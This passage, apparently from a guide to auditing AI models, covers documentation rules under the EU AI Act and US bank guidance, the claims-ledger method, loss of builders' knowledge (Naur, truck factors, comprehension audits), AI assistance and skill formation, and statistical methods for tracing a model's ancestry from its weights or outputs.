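A developer that publishes little may still have to keep records for regulators. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation must include something close to decision notes, because it has to cover the main design choices and the reasons for them. It must also cover the training process, where the data came from and how the developer selected it, the computing power used, and the results of tests.

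Companies that build products on the model are entitled to a separate set of documents about its abilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to produce the first two sets unless the model poses a systemic risk under the Act.

Developers can sign the Act's voluntary code of practice as a way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Act itself requires the EU representative of a non-EU developer to keep a copy for the same period. Most people leave a job sooner than that, so the records should help their successors. But neither rule requires developers to keep the training data, logs or checkpoints that an auditor would need to check the documentation.

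Independent auditors are not among the recipients, so they still have to negotiate with the developer, although the developer can hardly claim the documents don't exist. Voluntary standards for auditors fill only part of the gap. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for access to data and documentation but doesn't require access to the underlying code, the development process or the staff.

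The code of practice had little visible effect on public disclosure in 2025, when it was new. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly on downstream matters such as usage policies.

### The older standard in banking

American bank regulators have asked for this kind of paperwork for much longer. In a bulletin describing best practice, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2000), a federal regulator, said that before a bank started using a model, the people validating it should document their tests and their reasons for concluding that it was valid.

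In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance with a more demanding standard. Documentation had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. A successor auditor could apply this standard by giving the file to a competent stranger and asking them to explain the model. The OCC (2011) also said that comprehensive documentation "promotes continuity of operations", meaning the bank can keep operating when people leave.

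The regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has only two sentences under "Documentation". They call for "adequate" documentation, which "can help maximize the likelihood of continuity of operations", and no longer mention a reader unfamiliar with the model. Validators should still assess and document a model's design, including its assumptions, the builders' judgements and their choice of data. The guidance also keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. When a bank buys a model and the seller withholds the code or data, the bank should still try to understand its design and development data. None of this is enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank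 merely for departing from it.

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models. At a large bank, it would apply to the invented lender's approve-or-refuse model but not to a chatbot that explained the refusals to customers. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the exclusion leaves bankers to work out how to handle AI on their own.

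Rapid change in AI is a poor reason to do without a general standard for documentation. If a bank replaces its model every few months, staff will forget the reasons for old choices sooner, so written records of those reasons matter more. The regulators may still be right that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and they plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

### How a missing detail can spoil a test

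General standards like these can overlook small technical details that a test depends on. Many models don't take in a raw figure such as an income. The program first rescales it using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the training data:

$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$

Suppose the lender's builders standardized income using a mean of 30,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. Both numbers are missing from the records, so the auditor calculates replacements from a different sample of applicants and gets 40,000 and 20,000. To test whether income matters, the auditor raises the income of refused applicants to 50,000, which becomes $z = 0.5$ with the replacement numbers. On the scale the builders used, 0.5 represents an income of 35,000, because $30{,}000 + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 35{,}000$.

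The model refuses everyone again. The auditor concludes that it ignores income, but the test does not show this, because a model that approved everyone with an income above 40,000 would also have refused them all. The result could be worse if the auditor had the columns in the wrong order, because the model might treat an applicant's debts as their income.

A similar mistake can happen in real audits. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, audited neural networks that predict how to run an electricity grid, including how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. They described the same grid to a network in two ways, for example by changing the order of the rows in a file, and checked whether the predictions agreed. If $f$ is the network, $d$ the original description, $T$ the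 change to the description and $P$ the step that puts the outputs back in their original places, a consistent network satisfies

$P\,f(T d) = f(d)$

The auditor doesn't need to know the right answer to run this test. Peng and Nair used 13 such changes on 17 configurations, two of them trained models and 15 with random weights. Every configuration failed at least six. For Microsoft's GridSFM-Open, reordering rows alone changed the cost implied by the predictions by a median of 23.4 per cent of the reference cost. The predictions also broke physical limits, so this figure measures inconsistency, not money lost. The published code helped them trace the problem to the steps that prepare the inputs, including an indexing bug, but they haven't tested a repaired model.

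Peng and Nair note that source code and a training recipe are enough to test an architecture with random weights. To test what a model has learned, an auditor also needs the trained weights, the exact preparation of the inputs, the normalisation statistics (the means and standard deviations above), the order of the columns, and a working path from input file to output.

Their own experiment shows what can go wrong. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another partly on altered descriptions of the same grids. The second appeared to have 87 per cent less error than the first on altered descriptions. Both networks took in coordinates calculated from the grid's wiring. Each set of coordinates is a vector $v$ satisfying $Lv = \lambda v$, where $L$ is a matrix describing the wiring and $\lambda$ is a number. The vector $-v$ also satisfies this equation, and different software may return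 either one.

Peng and Nair had calculated the coordinates on graphics chips during training but on ordinary processors during the audit. Switching only the software for this calculation, with the same weights, raised the first network's error from 0.0125 to 0.0885, while the second network's error changed by 3 per cent. Most of the apparent benefit of the new training method therefore came from the mismatch. Peng and Nair had trained the networks themselves and could rerun them both ways, but an outside auditor with the same weights and no record of the software would probably have credited the training method.

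The auditor can guard against this with little effort. Before running any other test, the auditor can ask for some inputs and the outputs that the developer's own system recorded for them, then check that the auditor's copy gives the same outputs.

### A claims ledger

A claims ledger is a table with one row for each recorded claim that the audit depends on. Each row gives the claim's source, a test that could contradict the claim, the test's result, and a status of confirmed, contradicted or untestable. A system card may contain hundreds of claims, so the auditor has to choose which ones to include. This ledger covers five invented claims about the invented lender's model.

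| Claim | Source | Test that could contradict it | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program rescales income with a mean of 30,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000 | Code | Rerun 200 applications and compare the scores with those in the lender's live system | All 200 scores match | Confirmed |
| The model in use is the checkpoint from step 40,000 | Training log | Compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with those of the saved checkpoints | It matches step 36,000 | Contradicted |
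| Approval rates for men and women differ by less than 5 percentage points | Evaluation results | Run 10,000 past applications, half from each group | The gap is 0.4 points | Confirmed |
| Income is the main factor in decisions | Model card | Raise the income of 475 poorer southerners to 50,000 and change nothing else | No new approvals | Contradicted |
| The training data excludes a branch that turned southerners away | Dataset description | Search the training file for that branch | The lender deleted the file | Untestable |

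The income test is informative only because the auditor had already confirmed the rescaling. The checkpoint result also affects the row for the lender's evaluation results, which may describe the unused weights from step 40,000. The auditor therefore has to measure the gap between men and women again on the file in use.

That measurement needs enough applications. The model approves about half of each group, so each decision has a standard deviation of about 0.5. With 500 men and 500 women, the earlier formula gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for the gap, so a true gap of 6 points would be just about plausible even if the measured gap were zero. With 10,000 applications, the standard error falls to 1 point, and a measured gap of 0.4 points is good evidence that the true gap is below 5.

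For the untestable claim, the auditor should also write down what is missing, who reported it missing, and whether the record never existed, is lost, or exists but is out of reach. If a backup turns up in two years, a successor can then see which claim to test. Without such a note, people may come to treat the claim as true because nobody contradicted it. Even without the record, a former employee may remember the branch, or the model's behaviour may hint at its training data.

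Failed and invalid tests also belong in the ledger, and Peng and Nair recommend keeping them. They checked that each change of description was valid before using it on a network, by running both versions of the grid through a conventional solver to confirm that the problem was the same. They left out one change on their smallest grid because the costs of the two versions differed by about seven parts in a billion, above their limit of one part in a billion.

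### Whether to read the records first

A serious objection to starting with the records is that they may anchor the auditor on the builders' account. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or explanation one meets. In a 1974 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of numbers in front of people and then asking them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25 per cent, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave 45. These people were guessing about something they knew little about. An auditor can test the model and so may be less susceptible, although a model card is also far more persuasive than a number on a wheel.

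The lender's model card lists income as the main factor, and a rule based on income matches 95 per cent of past decisions. An auditor who has read the card may well stop there, because the past decisions seem to confirm it. An auditor who hasn't read it has more reason to vary each input in turn, and would quickly find that district also affects the decisions.

An auditor can run some tests before reading most of the records. Peng and Nair's tests follow from the physics of electricity grids, and an auditor could design them without knowing what the developers thought of their models. Running them still requires the technical records, so a sensible compromise is to read the input format, column order and normalisation statistics first, and to leave the model card, evaluation results and decision notes until after a first round of tests. The auditor should write down and date the results and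 a provisional explanation before reading the rest. In a larger team, one person can read everything while another runs tests having read only the technical records.

Designing tests before reading the records takes time that a short audit may not have, and the tests will sometimes repeat what the developer has already done well. It also works less well for language models. An auditor who had never read about OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality would have had little reason to test it separately. With only a few days, it probably makes sense to design tests this way only for the one or two claims that matter most to the conclusion. Successors have often read their predecessors' conclusions before they plan any tests, so they may need to ask a colleague who hasn't read them to design the tests.

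## Learning from the builders, and what is lost when they leave

Someone who prepared the lender's training data may remember whether it included the branch that turned southerners away. Auditors could not learn this from any surviving file. Builders also know things nobody thought to write down, such as which designs they tried and dropped. Software engineers have long argued about how much of this knowledge can be documented.

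### Naur's argument

Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows that force equals mass times acceleration, and can also see how this applies to pendulums and planets and recognise similar cases.

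According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program know things that its documents can't fully convey. They can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with, and why each part of the program is the way it is. When someone wants the program to do something new, they can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so how best to fit the change in.

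Much of Naur's argument depends on programmers' ability to see how a new case resembles old ones. He held that people can't reduce such judgements to rules, just as they can't write down the criteria by which they recognise a face or a tune. A document can record how programmers handled past cases, but its reader must still judge which of them a new case resembles. Likewise, a manual may cite a design rule to justify a decision, but someone still had to judge that the rule applied.

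Naur supported this with two cases. In one, programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They had the full annotated text, extensive design notes and the original group's advice. Yet they several times proposed patches that would have ruined the design, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without this help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

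The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Customers' programmers, who had the documentation and training, regularly got stuck on problems that the original programmers easily solved.

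Naur called a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still gives useful results. People notice only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive the program, a new team must rebuild the theory, which he considered "strictly impossible" from documentation alone. He thought newcomers must work closely with people who have the theory, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher. If nobody is left to teach them, he recommended that they usually discard the old program and solve the problem afresh.

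### How far the argument holds

Naur adds that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original, which is a weaker claim than "strictly impossible". A different theory may be good enough for an auditor, who only needs a working understanding of the system. If the builders were wrong about something, the new theory may be better.

Naur's evidence is also thin. He criticised advocates of programming methods for not running controlled experiments, but offered only two anecdotes himself. The compiler's documentation described the right facilities, so perhaps the second group needed more time or better examples. Knowledge that people can't write as rules also doesn't necessarily have to stay in someone's head. Software now recognises faces after learning from examples, although nobody wrote down the criteria. Barn and Clark, who re-appraised Naur's paper, agree that a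 theory should underpin software design, but call for new tools to support this.

A weaker version of his claim still seems right. Documents are a slow and unreliable way to recover what a builder could explain in minutes, so an auditor should talk to builders while they are available.

The builders of a trained model can have a theory of the training program, the data and the scoring, but not of the weights. When they leave, the auditor loses the reasons for their choices, but the builders never had a full explanation of the model's behaviour to give. Starting afresh is also less useful than it is with conventional software. A new team can write another compiler for the same language, but training a new model won't explain why the lender's old one refused last year's applicants.

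### How few people a project depends on

Programmers call the smallest number of people whose departure would put a project in serious trouble its truck factor, because a truck might hit them. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used each project's history to score every developer's degree of authorship of every file:

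$\text{DOA} = 3.293 + 1.098\,FA + 0.164\,DL - 0.321\ln(1 + AC)$

Here $FA$ is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, $DL$ is the number of changes the developer made to it, and $AC$ is the number that other people made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the file's highest score. The program then removes the author with the most files, and repeats this until the remaining authors cover less than half of the files. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

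Suppose a project has 100 files, with Ana the only author of 45, Ben of 30 and Cleo of 25. If Ana leaves, the others still cover 55 files. If Ben leaves too, Cleo covers only 25, so the truck factor is 2. A successor auditor could run the same calculation on a developer's code to find the files whose authors have all left, which would be 75 files in this example.

Avelino and colleagues chose popular projects with many contributors, yet 65 per cent had an estimated truck factor of 1 or 2. The estimates can depend heavily on which files the program counts. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 until the researchers excluded thousands of short installation recipes, which reduced it to 2. They also surveyed developers from 67 of the projects. In 84 per cent of the valid answers, developers at least partly agreed that the method had found the main authors, but only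 53 per cent were at least partly positive about the truck factor itself.

Losing these people doesn't always end a project. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) studies projects that all their key developers have abandoned, and counts a project as surviving if new ones take over its maintenance. Survival in this sense shows that somebody can maintain the code, but perhaps not that they know why it was written that way. The full title of *Myth* (2024) dismisses the idea that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities. The paper cites a study by Calefato and colleagues, which found that developers who abandon an open-source project have a 35 to 55 per cent chance of returning.

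These studies are evidence by analogy. They cover open-source software and measure who wrote the files, whereas an auditor of a trained model needs people who can explain the data, the scoring and the abandoned runs. Code histories record little of that. Someone who leaves an AI company for a competitor may also be less free to help than a volunteer who has stopped contributing to an open-source project. The departure of the two researchers who created OpenAI's Books1 and Books2 is more direct evidence, but it is only one case.

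### Interviewing builders

Builders can report firsthand which data they chose, what they expected from it and which runs they stopped. But their explanations of the model's behavior are usually hypotheses, which the auditor should test like any others. Interviews therefore work best when they focus on what the builders did or saw, especially details that finished documents tend to omit.

The answers in this table come from an invented builder at the lender.

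| Question | Answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which options did you reject? | "We tried leaving out district, but the model matched fewer of the loan officers' decisions." | Find that run in the training log and compare its score |
| Which runs failed? | "After step 36,000 it began approving everyone, so we went back." | Look for a restart in the log, and run the later checkpoints |
| What oddities did you notice? | "It refused some very rich people from the south." | Submit similar applicants to the model |
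| Why did you choose this data? | "One year was too little, so we used ten. I think the old southern branch was in there." | Compare the number of rows in the log with the lender's yearly totals, with and without that branch |

The answer about failed runs would explain why the lender uses the checkpoint from step 36,000 when its log lists step 40,000. It could also be wrong, because people misremember and may play down an embarrassing mistake. If the log shows no restart, the auditor shouldn't assume that the log is right, because the builders may have deleted the failed run. In that case, the interview has revealed a gap in the records.

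Before interviewing a builder, the auditor needs to settle what they may publish from the conversation. It helps to ask an open question before showing the builder any document, and then to use the log to prompt their memory. The auditor should ask how the builder knows each thing, whether they knew it at the time or learned it later, and who else would know. Matching accounts from two builders are better evidence if they were given separately than if the builders agreed in a meeting. The auditor should interview builders who are about to leave before the others, ideally while they can still work through a real problem with a successor, as Naur recommended.

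### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which turn this kind of questioning into an examination with consequences. The audits are meant to test whether the people responsible for a contribution understand it, though an auditor would also learn a good deal about the work. A contribution might be a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or an experiment and its conclusions. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.

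The auditors, who need the technical knowledge of subject experts, first spend time inside the company learning its systems. They then follow its work and choose what to audit, some of it at random and some because of warning signs such as a sudden increase in code. If a share $f$ of contributions would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$1 - (1 - f)^n$

A 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25 per cent, and 90 if it is 5 per cent.

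The auditors study the code, results and decision records before the team knows of the audit. If they then decide that no meeting is necessary, they write a short report explaining why. They can't skip the meeting for contributions chosen at random. When they do hold a meeting, they call it at short notice and can insist that particular contributors attend. It might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed. Contributors can use AI tools to find and display things but not to analyse them or compose answers, and they must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

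At least one person present has to be able to answer on each important aspect. The required depth depends on the subject.

| Tier | What it covers | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the implementation behaves, and the process | Thorough understanding |
| Familiarity | Key findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate diligence |
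| Limited | Model internals and root causes of model behaviour | No more than the level of understanding common in the industry |

The lender's builders could therefore pass without knowing that their model decides by district, as long as they could explain the data, code, process and test results. A pass shows that builders understand how they made their model, but most questions about its behaviour require other kinds of audit.

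Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built a system that trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the team leader wrongly says the system excludes it. The code fills in the run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could win. The team fails because nobody knew this, and a fixed questionnaire would probably have missed the problem.

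In the other case, an engineer reran a test after an odd result and reported only the second run. The engineer can list the likely causes but can't justify excluding the first run. The team still passes, with recommendations, because bad scientific judgement is not a failure of comprehension under these rules. A team can therefore pass with a wrong result, which matters to an auditor who relies on somebody else's comprehension audit.

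After a failure, the developer must pause the release, including internal use, of any system that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have verified the fix. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. If the gap is smaller, the contribution gets a conditional pass with a deadline. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution is on hold until it does. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

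If a team has a gap in its knowledge because a key contributor left, the rules allow it a conditional pass where it might otherwise have failed. People who continue to extend the departed person's work must show within a set period that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems. This is fair to the people who remain, but the gap is just as large as if they had never paid attention. Naur would probably doubt that two months with the documents is enough.

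### Rehearsed answers and cost

A team could study its own code the night before an auditor's questions, or memorise answers written by AI. Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make this harder. Knowledge crammed afterwards is misleading if the auditor wants to know whether people understood a system when they approved it. An auditor who only wants to learn how the system works can still use such answers if checking confirms them.

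Bodkin and colleagues also want the meetings to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's performance review, so that people can admit what they don't know. This may be hard to sustain when such an admission can stop a colleague's release.

By one estimate, a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time external auditors about three months. Excluding training and setting up access, it would require about 1,000 hours from the auditors, or roughly 45 per audit, and 150 hours from the developer's staff. The staff hours are small for a large AI company, but people with the skills to do the auditing are scarce. Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company. If a pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood everything or the audits were too weak to reveal the gaps.

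### Less review for each line of code

Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open, to see whether people are already paying less attention. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before programmers commonly used AI agents to code, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17 per cent of pull requests (batches of submitted code that colleagues can review and comment on) showed traces of AI use, and the median regular contributor was submitting 183 per cent more code.

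People still reviewed around 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, about the same share as before. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors. The clearest change was in comments on reviewed code, which fell from 3.96 to 1.82 per thousand lines for code that showed no sign of AI. AI-assisted code received 1.44 comments per thousand lines in June 2026.

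Much of that fall comes from the growing size of pull requests. Multiplying out the published figures for code without traces of AI gives about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter. Over the same period, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600. The line counts include automatically generated files, which may need little review, and a comment is only a rough sign of understanding. Private AI companies may also work differently.

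### What AI help does to understanding

A builder who used AI may know less about their own work, even on the day they finish it. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. All had at least a year's experience with Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small coding exercises with Trio. Half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

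Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and one that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if AI had no effect. The AI group was not significantly faster. The groups differed most on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own.

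Scores seemed to depend on how people used AI. Four people who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked only conceptual questions scored 65 per cent, close to the average for people without AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked it about that code scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more curious or able.

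In *Opinionated Read*, a review of the experiment, a blogger objects that a quiz taken straight after a task measures recall more than skill, and that the method is described too vaguely for anyone to repeat the experiment. Both criticisms are fair. The blogger also claims that the least experienced programmers became much faster with AI without learning less, but the two groups together included only four such programmers. The experiment lasted about an hour and used an assistant that answers questions in a chat. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss in learning to be at least as great with AI agents, which need less human involvement, but they didn't test this.

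In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. In a comprehension audit, an auditor who bans AI assistance during an interview should probably hold it in person or watch the interviewee's screen.

### What to ask when AI wrote the code

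Some builders at AI companies say they have lost track of their work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who said that on some days "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development. By its definition, the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result, though that person can do so without understanding the code.

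In Naur's terms, a program that no person has ever understood is dead from the start. The usual measures of code ownership can miss this. The truck factor formula counts whoever submitted a change as its author, so a developer who approved 50 files written by AI would count as the author of all of them. Their departure would look like a serious loss of knowledge, even though they may never have understood much of the code.

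Such a person can still tell the auditor what they wanted, what instructions they gave, which results they rejected, what they checked themselves and why they thought the final version was good enough. If they never checked some part, the auditor knows to test it.

An auditor can check many of these answers against transcripts of the builders' sessions with the AI, if the developer keeps them. A transcript contains the exact instructions, which is more than most people remember about code they wrote by hand. It may show whether the builder opened the output, questioned it or accepted it within seconds. An auditor negotiating access should ask for these transcripts, and anyone who takes over from a departing employee should make sure nobody deletes them.

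The auditor can also ask a current AI model to explain the old code. This may save weeks, but the explanation is a new interpretation, even if the same model wrote the code. It belongs in the claims ledger, with a test that could contradict it.

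## Recovering a model's origin and training history

Training leaves traces in a model. An auditor who has the model but can't consult its builders or their records can sometimes use these traces to work out which older model the weights came from, what kinds of text the developer used, and what the latest fine-tuning changed. Researchers have measured error rates for several of the methods for doing this.

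### Ancestry from the weights

Many models are made by downloading someone else's model, fine-tuning it and releasing it under a new name. If auditors can identify the parent model, they can draw on its records and known faults, and compare the newer model with it. Hugging Face lets people name a parent when they upload a model, but it neither requires nor checks this. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60 per cent of the models on the site had no documented parent.

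A similarity score between two models is hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving one of its models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, because a statistic computed from the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied it. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which range from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

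Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, worked out how much agreement to expect by chance. Their null hypothesis is that two models, with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, started from independent random weights:

$H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2$

The test returns a p-value, the chance of seeing at least this much agreement if the null hypothesis is true.

One way to test whether two models share an origin relies on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units. A layer contains thousands of these units, each calculating one number. If a programmer swaps unit 3 with unit 7, along with their connections, the model's outputs stay the same. The starting weights are random, with no preferred order, and the usual training methods apply the same rules to every unit. So there is no reason to expect unit 3 in one model to resemble unit 3 in another unless the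 models share an origin.

The test pairs each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, using every unit once. It then measures how well the pairing $\pi$ preserves the original order of the $h$ units:

$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} (i - \pi(i))^2}{h(h^2-1)}$

In a layer with five units, the units of a fine-tuned copy would probably match the original's in order, 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and so on, giving $r = 1$. The units of an unrelated model might match in the order 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, giving $r = 1 - 132/120 = -0.1$. Five units would match in perfect order by chance once in 120 tries. With thousands of units, even a modest correlation is very unlikely to be chance. The test also combines the evidence from all the layers.

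Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open-weights models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 shared an ancestor, and the test identified all of them with extremely small p-values. One of these related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

The p-value is valid whatever the other developer has done, so a dishonest developer can't create a false match. But they can hide a true one by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. A second test handles such shuffling. Each unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle that preserves the outputs apparently has to move both sets together. The auditor pairs the two models' units twice, using one set of weights each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. This test gives no exact p-value, but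 its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread about as evenly as p-values should be. It still detected related models after Zhu and colleagues had retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had kept in a smaller one.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) offer a faster score that shuffling doesn't affect either. They multiply the matrices within each layer, remove a component that unrelated models also share, and compare what remains. Related models score near 1 and unrelated models near 0. The score separated the two groups perfectly in a test on 45 pairs of small language models, and it correctly sorted three descendants of Llama 2 from seven unrelated models of the same design. These samples are too small to show much about rare errors.

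Neither method can show which of two related models was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third. To find out, the auditor needs other evidence, such as release dates or a training log.

Some models have several parents, because developers can average the weights of related models, as the Olmo team did between two of its training runs. Bin Adil and Aamir try to recover the proportions. They sample about half a million weights of each type from the same positions in every model, and look for the mixture of candidate parents $x_i$ that best reproduces the merged model $y$:

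$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$

If a weight is 0.20 in one parent model, 0.30 in the other and 0.27 in the merged model, the second parent's share is 70 per cent. A single weight could give that figure by chance, but half a million weights are unlikely to. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates came within 0.011 of the true proportions. However, adding an irrelevant second parent also improves the fit a little. On a scale where an exact merge scores about 1, an ordinary fine-tuned sibling scores about 0.25 and a merge that was later fine-tuned scores about 0.4, so the last two can be hard to tell apart.

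### Ancestry from outputs alone

An auditor with black-box access can't compare units, but can ask two models to continue the same text. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, count how often a suspected parent $f$ and a newer model $g$ choose the same next token over $T$ random prompts:

$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[f(x_j) = g(x_j)]$

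The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. The auditor calculates the same share $\mu_i$ for a set of control models that are not ancestors of $g$. For each control, the null hypothesis is $\mu \le \mu_i$. The auditor names $f$ as the parent only after rejecting every one of these hypotheses, correcting for the number of comparisons.

Suppose the suspected parent agrees with the newer model on 45 per cent of prompts and the closest control agrees on 38 per cent. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap is more than three standard errors. With 100 prompts, the gap is only about one standard error, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance.

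With 3,000 prompts, on two collections totalling more than 600 public models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parents, and 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it identified were correct. Using more prompts helped it find more parents but also produced more false matches, because it began to pick up weaker similarities that had other causes. The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four random controls on the more varied collection, fewer than 10 per cent of the matches were correct. Two medical models may well agree with each other more than either agrees with a general one, so the controls for a medical model should include other medical models.

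Shared training data is harder to rule out as the reason two models give similar answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words to which models assign high probability on 250 factual questions. Models trained separately on identical data had an average overlap of 0.48, while fine-tuned versions of the same base model had only 0.39. Correcting for differences in vocabulary narrowed the gap, to 0.35 and 0.33, but didn't reverse it. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that the outputs of CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two unrelated models did. Similar answers therefore tell an auditor that two models share some history, but they may share training data rather than weights.

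If several ancestors are possible, the auditor can compile a shortlist. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test whether any candidate is unusually close to the model. If so, they add the closest one to the shortlist and test the rest, repeating until none stands out. In one experiment with 50 candidates and two true ancestors, the shortlist contained both in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 names on average. The method guarantees a limit on the chance of missing a true ancestor, but not that every name on the list is correct. Even this guarantee strictly holds only as the number of prompts approaches infinity.

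*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training examples to distinguish a model's descendants from other models trained on the same data. Models remember recent examples slightly better than old ones. If a developer shuffled the data before training, the developer's model and its descendants should therefore give higher probability to examples that came later in that order. A model trained on the same text in a different order should show no such trend. The auditor measures the correlation between each example's position and the probability the suspect model gives it.

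The correlation is only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models and got p-values of about $10^{-8}$ or less in all but six cases. The test requires the parent's training order. An in-house successor may find this in the logs, but outsiders have it only for the most open models. An auditor who can't query the suspect model and has only some text it generated needs several hundred thousand tokens of that text, or has to retrain part of the parent.

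The same test can contradict a model's documentation. According to its documentation, a Pythia model often used in research on training was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model instead matches the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. An auditor keeping a claims ledger would then change the dataset description from untestable to contradicted.

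### The data mix behind a tokenizer

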